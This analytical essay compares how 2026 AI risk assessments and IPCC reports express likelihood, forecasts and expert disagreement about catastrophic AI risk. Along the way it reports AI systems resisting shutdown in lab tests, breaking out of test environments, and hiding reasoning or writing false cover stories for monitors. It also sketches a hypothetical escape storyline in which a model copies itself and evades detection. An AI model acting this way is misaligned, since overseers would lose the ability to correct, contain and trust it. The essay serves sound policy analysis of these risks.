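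The International AI Safety Report uses the word "likely" in the ordinary way, without tying it to a percentage. For example, it says that general-purpose AI "will likely automate" many cognitive tasks. An official used to IPCC reports might take this to mean a probability of at least 66%, but nothing in the text supports that reading.

### Forecasts and scenarios for 2030

The second edition does contain some probabilities about what AI will be able to do, which Bengio lists among its main additions. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI research would soon speed up enough to fit six years of progress, like that from 2018 to 2024, into two. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions. These estimates are relevant to catastrophe because Bengio and colleagues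 think automated AI research could bring loss of control closer, but the report gives no matching probability for what might follow such a speed-up.

In another forecast, experts gave a 50% chance that AI would reach 75% accuracy by 2030 on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics test. By July 2026, the United Nations panel had reported a best score of 88% on FrontierMath. This shows how soon a number in such a report can go out of date, though one early success does not show that the forecasters are generally too cautious.

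The edition also includes four scenarios that the OECD developed with the writers:

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | do quickly some tasks that take people hours, but need a lot of support | speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | work as useful assistants on structured tasks | discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
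| Progress continues | complete many professional tasks that take people a month | computer chips over five decades |
| Progress accelerates | match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 |

Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and give no probability for any of them. Each comes with a "pathway", an account of how the world could get there. In the first, for instance, larger training runs bring diminishing returns and investors pull back. In the last, AI systems contribute more and more to their own development.

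This is close to AR6's storyline method, but AR6's ice storyline ended in a sea level that a city can compare with the height of its defences, while the OECD scenarios cover only what AI can do and not the consequences. A minister who wanted to know the chance of losing control of AI by 2030 would need the probability of each scenario and the probability of losing control within it, and the scenarios come with neither. If the fourth scenario had a 10% chance of happening and carried a 5% risk of losing control, it would add 0.5 percentage points to the overall chance. With a 30% chance and a 20% risk, it would add 6 points.

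The writers openly describe expert disagreement about capabilities and jobs. Some experts expect AI progress to hit limits in data or energy, while others expect it to speed up. Economists disagree about whether new work will replace the jobs that AI automates. In both cases, the writers explain which assumptions divide the two sides. For loss of control, they instead list the missing evidence: detailed accounts of how it could happen, estimates of the uncertainty, and agreed thresholds for when a model becomes dangerous enough to require safeguards.

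### What the UN panel published in 2026

The United Nations panel uses stronger language, warning that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". But it does not define "catastrophic", whereas *Climate Endgame*, by Kemp and colleagues, sets a threshold. The panel's examples of misuse range from fraud and financial manipulation to biotechnology, so the harm could be anything from one emptied bank account to millions of deaths.

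The panel writes that as people let AI systems act more independently, the risk of losing control of "one or more AI agents grows significantly". It reports that no reliable method exists for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that AI systems in laboratory tests have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It does not repeat the February finding that current systems lack the capabilities needed for loss of control.

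The two groups use "loss of control" differently, so the apparent sharp change in five months may partly reflect their definitions. If a single agent escaped someone's control, deleted a company's files and was then switched off, that would count under the UN panel's wording but not under the AI Safety Report's definition, which requires that nobody have a clear way to regain control. The panel also gives no starting level for a risk that "grows significantly", so it could mean a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% or from 5% to 20%.

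The panel had newer evidence on cyberattacks. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, so that they could find flaws in their own software. It uncovered a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On CyberGym, a test in which AI agents have to reproduce known vulnerabilities, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. After the makers of the Firefox browser began using such models, they fixed 423 security bugs in one month, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The Firefox fixes show how such models can help defenders, but the panel stresses that the same ability also helps attackers.

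The panel is more cautious about biology. It reports studies in which AI lowers the expertise needed to develop a dangerous pathogen, but says the extent of the risk remains "poorly understood". It gives this as an example of a subject on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. Loss of control is not among its examples, even though in February Bengio and colleagues had found too little evidence to determine whether today's systems would develop in that direction. New evidence might justify this difference, which the panel does not discuss.

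The panel also does not use a likelihood or confidence scale. It describes a short-, medium- and long-term future for AI that ends with self-improving agents, but gives no dates or probabilities. The OECD's scenarios, by contrast, include one in which progress stops. The panel handles disagreement much better in its pages on economics, which give forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output. It could have presented the range of expert opinion on catastrophic outcomes in the same way.

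Tucker and colleagues ask for calibrated language of this kind, although they think the panel already gives frontier AI and catastrophic risk too much prominence. They suspect that this emphasis reflects the research interests of the panel's best-known members. The contents only partly support their criticism. Only two of the eight main findings about the evidence, those on measuring AI and on autonomous agents, discuss loss of control at any length. Most of the others concern who benefits from AI, who controls it, and its effects on human rights and public debate. The panel lists possible thematic briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety and financial markets, but none specifically on catastrophic risk.

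The UN panel's report does not cover autonomous weapons because governments, acting through the General Assembly, limited the panel to the non-military domain. The panel also treats chemical and biological misuse as outside its mandate wherever it concerns the military, though a lone attacker who used AI to make a pathogen would fall within its scope. The panel discloses these exclusions in a short passage near the end of the report, after the findings.

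## Whether AI risk assessments lean away from catastrophe

Researchers have interviewed IPCC authors, observed their meetings and compared decades of their projections with measurements. AI risk assessments are too new for most of this research. Some explanations for caution in climate assessments therefore apply to AI only by analogy, although direct evidence already supports applying others.

### Which causes of caution carry over

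Brysse and colleagues argue that scientists require more evidence for alarming conclusions than for undramatic ones. One part of the 2026 International AI Safety Report fits this pattern. Bengio and colleagues warn that it is hard to prove that an AI system cannot perform a dangerous task, because test results depend heavily on the examples and prompts that testers choose. Yet they state flatly that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control, which means accepting a reassuring claim on a kind of evidence that they call weak elsewhere. But a system would need several abilities at once to escape control, including long-term planning and evading oversight. Clear failure at any one of them would support the finding, and the models of 2025 did fail at long tasks.

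Elsewhere, the AI report readily includes dramatic possibilities. Its chapter on loss of control notes that some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the danger in time. But the executive summary, which is all many officials will read, defines loss of control without mentioning extinction or this disagreement. AR4's Summary for Policymakers also left out a warning that appeared in the underlying chapter. No government approved the AI summary, so the writers made this cut themselves, perhaps only to save space.

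The best-supported cause is reliance on published evidence. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have models far more powerful than those they sell. Assessors who work from public documents know little about the unreleased models. Even an evaluator with inside access can't pass on everything it learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

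METR found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it is not necessarily more alarming than the public evidence. But when capabilities are rising, estimates based on old evidence will usually be too low, whatever the assessors' temperament.

There is some evidence for fear of false alarms too. In 2019 OpenAI warned that people could use its language model GPT-2 to mass-produce propaganda, and The Blaze brought up that warning in 2026 when it questioned whether a new Anthropic model was as dangerous as the company claimed. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)). His account resembles James Hansen's description of glaciologists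 who were worried in private but did not say so publicly. But Coxon was describing people at AI companies, and the claim that the two assessments also understate their writers' concerns would rest on analogy alone.

The need for wording that everyone can accept should matter less for the International AI Safety Report, because its chair can overrule objections. Where it does have an effect, it may lead writers to leave out a number instead of lowering it. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 20% will struggle to agree on a useful range, but both can accept a sentence that calls the likelihood uncertain. Both AI assessments contain such sentences. The idea that a search for agreement produced them is a guess based on the IPCC, since outsiders can't see how the wording changed between drafts.

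Companies have more control over the evidence in AI risk assessments than they had in climate science. Oil producers could attack the IPCC's findings, but they did not control the temperature measurements. AI developers run the most advanced models and decide who may test them and what the testers may publish, so they can shape an assessment without asking anyone to change the text. The claim that governments soften the AI reports has much less support. Delegates cannot veto the text, and the suspicion that they pressure the writers in private is based only on the IPCC precedent.

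### Forces that push towards alarm

People who think AI could kill everyone have more reason to spend months on a safety report than people who consider the idea a distraction, so a group writing one could lean towards alarm from the start. This is plausible, but readers don't know how likely the writers or the UN panel's members think such a catastrophe is, so they can't tell how large any lean is.

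Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. He has the final say over the report, which gives him more influence than any single IPCC author has. The report shows little sign that he used this influence to promote his own fears. It includes a scenario in which progress stops, gives sceptical forecasters' lower estimates alongside the higher ones, and finds that current systems cannot cause loss of control. A critic could still object that the chair chose the subject, and that a report on "emerging risks" will make AI look dangerous even if every sentence in it is fair.

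Developers can gain from frightening claims, because a model that is too dangerous to release must also be powerful. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that it would at first limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to impress investors while assuring governments that their models were acceptably safe. OpenAI's announcement could persuade investors that the product is valuable, but it could also give regulators a reason to step in. Companies therefore have reasons both to exaggerate danger and to play it down, and the evidence they supply to assessors could be skewed in either direction. Coxon insisted that the fear was "not a marketing stunt", and he had less reason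 than most to advertise the company's products because he had just resigned.

### The 2026 edition a year after its cut-off

Dated statements about what AI can do offer a more direct test. Bengio and colleagues judged that developments during 2025 had been largely consistent with the rapid progress described in their first edition. The second edition aged faster:

| Second edition | Later in 2026 |
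|---|---|
| The best systems complete half of software tasks that take people just over two hours | Up to 27 hours for public models |
| Task length doubles about every seven months | About every 3.6 months |
| Most experts agree that AI cannot solve mathematics problems that need novel insight | A mathematician used an unreleased Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis |
| Systems show simple forms of evading oversight in laboratory settings | Models broke out of test environments and into real computer systems |

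The newer task lengths come from METR's November 2026 update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to finish it. If the length had kept doubling every seven months, it would have grown from two hours to about six by November, but it was more than four times that.

Part of that gap may come from the measurements, because METR had added new and harder tasks. ErnestScribbler's (2026) reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Dividing 27 hours by 2.3 still leaves almost 12 hours. The doubling time was much more reliable, changing by less than 10% in every variation.

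Bengio and colleagues wrote that if the seven-month trend continued, AI could complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030, at an 80% success rate. They did not predict that it would continue. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's revised estimates soon pointed to growth of about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The trend in the report was therefore out of date almost as soon as it was published.

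The summer's break-outs do not refute the finding that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. OpenAI and Anthropic discovered the break-outs, announced them and paused some of their evaluations (Fortune (2026)), so people still had a way to regain control. But the break-outs undermine one reason for the finding, that models had shown such behaviour only in simple forms and in the laboratory.

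Specialists outside the report also guessed too low. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts about the future of AI and other threats. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what then happened on four tests of AI:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
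|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four results are not independent, because rapid progress in language models contributed to all of them. If they were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by about 65 to one, but the true ratio is much lower.

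The forecasters expected too much progress in green technology, so they did not simply avoid dramatic predictions. The median superforecaster thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert thought $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Over the 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither group beat a formula that extended the current trend.

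Corrections can also overshoot. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast that AI would reach 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. Less than two months later, after a new model reached about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's figure of 27 hours in November was close to her original forecast, though the comparison is rough because the tasks had changed.

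Some limits on what AI models can do have also persisted. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train a model by trial and error on mathematics and code because a computer can check the answers, but they can't do this as easily on tasks that require judgement. Epoch AI, a research group, cautions that the acceleration it measured since 2024 may not extend to work that is harder to check.

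The sharpest challenge to the task-length charts is *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares an extrapolation of METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolation gave a task length of 26.7 hours for September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam acknowledges objections, including that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic, which has released less data, may be far ahead. The difference still matters for loss of control, because a system trying to evade human control would face messy problems that weren't designed to have checkable answers.

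### Why faster progress does not prove greater danger

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control. AI systems must have the necessary capabilities and tend to use them against people's intentions, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity to do so. Suppose someone gives these conditions chances of 50%, 10% and 20%, each assuming the earlier ones hold. The overall chance is 1%. If that person learns that the capabilities are certain to arrive, and changes nothing else, the overall chance rises only to 2%.

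Someone who had given the capabilities a 1% chance would have to multiply their estimate by 100. Progress should therefore raise sceptics' estimates more than those of people who expected it. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, while the experts gave 9%.

The probabilities of the other two conditions can also change. Mills's sources told her that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them, which is a reason to raise the second probability. Better containment would be a reason to lower the third. A benchmark score can't measure the net effect of these changes.

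The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate the tournament's participants were on short-term questions and how worried they were about existential risk. The forecasters' record is good evidence that people underestimated AI's capabilities, but not that they underestimated the chance of catastrophe.

The pace of AI research connects the two questions most closely, because faster progress could leave less time to fix problems. In the 2026 edition, superforecasters gave an 8% chance that AI progress would soon triple in pace. In November METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the speed-up (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The estimate covers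 one company over a short period and uses a different baseline from the forecast, but it still makes 8% look low.

### Experts' probabilities and insiders' fears

Neither AI assessment gives a probability of catastrophe, so the only figures to set beside their wording come from surveys and forecasting exercises:

| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 59 people attending a 2026 meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk | human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% (median) |
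| Concerned specialists in a group of 22 people who disagreed about AI | existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics in the same group, mostly superforecasters | the same | 0.12% |
| 272 experts from 37 countries | a catastrophe within five years from each of 18 kinds of AI risk | more than 10% |

The 25% figure comes from people who had gathered to discuss existential security, so it is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. The survey in the last row had a broader panel but a much lower threshold for catastrophe. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the threshold was more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina alone cost more than $100 billion. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing such a catastrophe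 within five years, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. Either the experts expect that, or they think the risks would tend to occur together, or they did not consider how their answers combine.

The concerned specialists' estimate is more than 160 times the sceptics'. In the 2022 tournament, individual estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. Bengio and colleagues call the likelihood of loss of control "unusually ambiguous", which is a fair description of this spread. Their wording doesn't understate what experts think, but officials can learn very little from it, because a minister who assumes 0.001% and one who assumes 50% could both find it consistent with their view. Even the sceptics' 0.12% would mean an expected loss of almost 10 million lives if the catastrophe killed everyone.

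People inside the companies sound more alarmed than either report. Mills, who spoke to more than two dozen sources, writes that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their internal models can be released safely. Some of these insiders think the problem can be fixed, and others want the companies to stop training new models. Another article, in Fortune (2026), quotes a researcher saying "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

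Insiders deserve to be taken seriously because they have seen models and test results that the assessors haven't. But worried employees are also more likely to talk to a journalist, and two dozen sources can't show what share of the staff agrees with them. Outside panels expect slower change. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists estimated when AI would outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by 2030. A report that is much too cautious by the standard of one of these views could be alarmist by the standard of the other.

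Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, infers from METR's findings at Anthropic that AI systems may be less than a year from improving themselves without human help, and he expects this would probably go very badly. On that timeline, a February finding of no immediate danger would go out of date far too quickly for annual updates. His inference depends on the recent acceleration continuing, and he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

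The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known critics on the other side. They regard AI as a "normal technology", like electricity, that will transform society over decades because organisations adopt new tools slowly and people can adapt along the way. They think assessments that dwell on sudden loss of control draw attention away from more ordinary harms. Tucker and colleagues make a similar criticism of the UN panel. Kapoor was not surprised that the models did poorly on METR's open-ended tasks, and he welcomed the attempt to measure their performance.

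Much of this dispute depends on whether training AI on problems with checkable answers will also make it better at messy ones. If it does, Naam's 12 minutes should grow quickly over the next year or two. Otherwise, the long tasks on METR's chart will remain a poor guide to what AI can do outside a test. Slow adoption would be less reassuring about escape than about jobs, because the models that broke out in the summer did so inside the companies that built them, before any customer had adopted them.

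### What each remedy would fix

Recording dissent would help the UN panel most, because readers can't tell which points its members reject. Publishing the number of members who support each main finding would fix this with little effort. It would also make bold claims easier to include, because members who disagreed could record their dissent instead of blocking them. But these counts would only show disagreement among the panel's members. Even a unanimous vote could reflect a biased selection of members, if alarmed experts are more likely to volunteer or governments prefer to appoint moderate ones.

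Expert elicitation would supply the missing probabilities, and the questions already exist. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes asking experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. Kemp and colleagues used the same 10% threshold to define global decimation risk, so an assessor could compare answers about AI directly with answers about climate.

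The result would depend heavily on whom the assessors asked. With the two groups in the table, a panel of 10% concerned specialists and 90% sceptics would give an average of about 2%, and reversing the proportions would give 18%. Weighting specialists by their scores on test questions, as Bamber and colleagues did for ice sheets, would probably help little with AI, because short-term accuracy hardly correlates with views on existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy at all, since there are no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. Publishing the full spread of estimates for each group would meet part of their objection and keep readers from treating the average as a measurement of the risk.

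Conditional forecasts may be more useful than a single probability. In the 2026 edition, forecasters gave an 8% chance that AI progress would triple in pace, but an 18% chance if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. A government can monitor whether AI has reached that point. AR6's list of conditions for very high climate sensitivity is useful in the same way.

Storylines for AI would fill the gap left by the OECD scenarios, which stop at capabilities. One could begin with an event like those of summer 2026, in which a model under test gets into another company's computers. It could then follow the model as it pays for computing power, copies itself, avoids detection and resists attempts to shut it down. At each step, the writers would name the barriers the model faces. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that models in 2025 could not reliably pass the identity checks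 needed to rent cloud computers. Officials could use the storyline to decide which barriers to strengthen, even if they had no idea how likely the whole sequence was.

A vivid scenario can seem more probable than it is. If a scenario has five steps, and each has a 50% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole sequence has about a 3% chance. AI risk reports should also avoid AR6's label "low-likelihood" unless someone has estimated the likelihood.

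None of these remedies would give assessors the evidence that companies keep private, and the case for understatement is strongest where that evidence is missing. Assessors would need access to unreleased models, or at least to the results of testing them. METR's terms at Anthropic show how this could work without exposing trade secrets. Anthropic could redact confidential material, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and tell readers when an important conclusion depended on it. The Key Updates between annual editions would then be more useful, because their writers could include newer information than the companies' public announcements.
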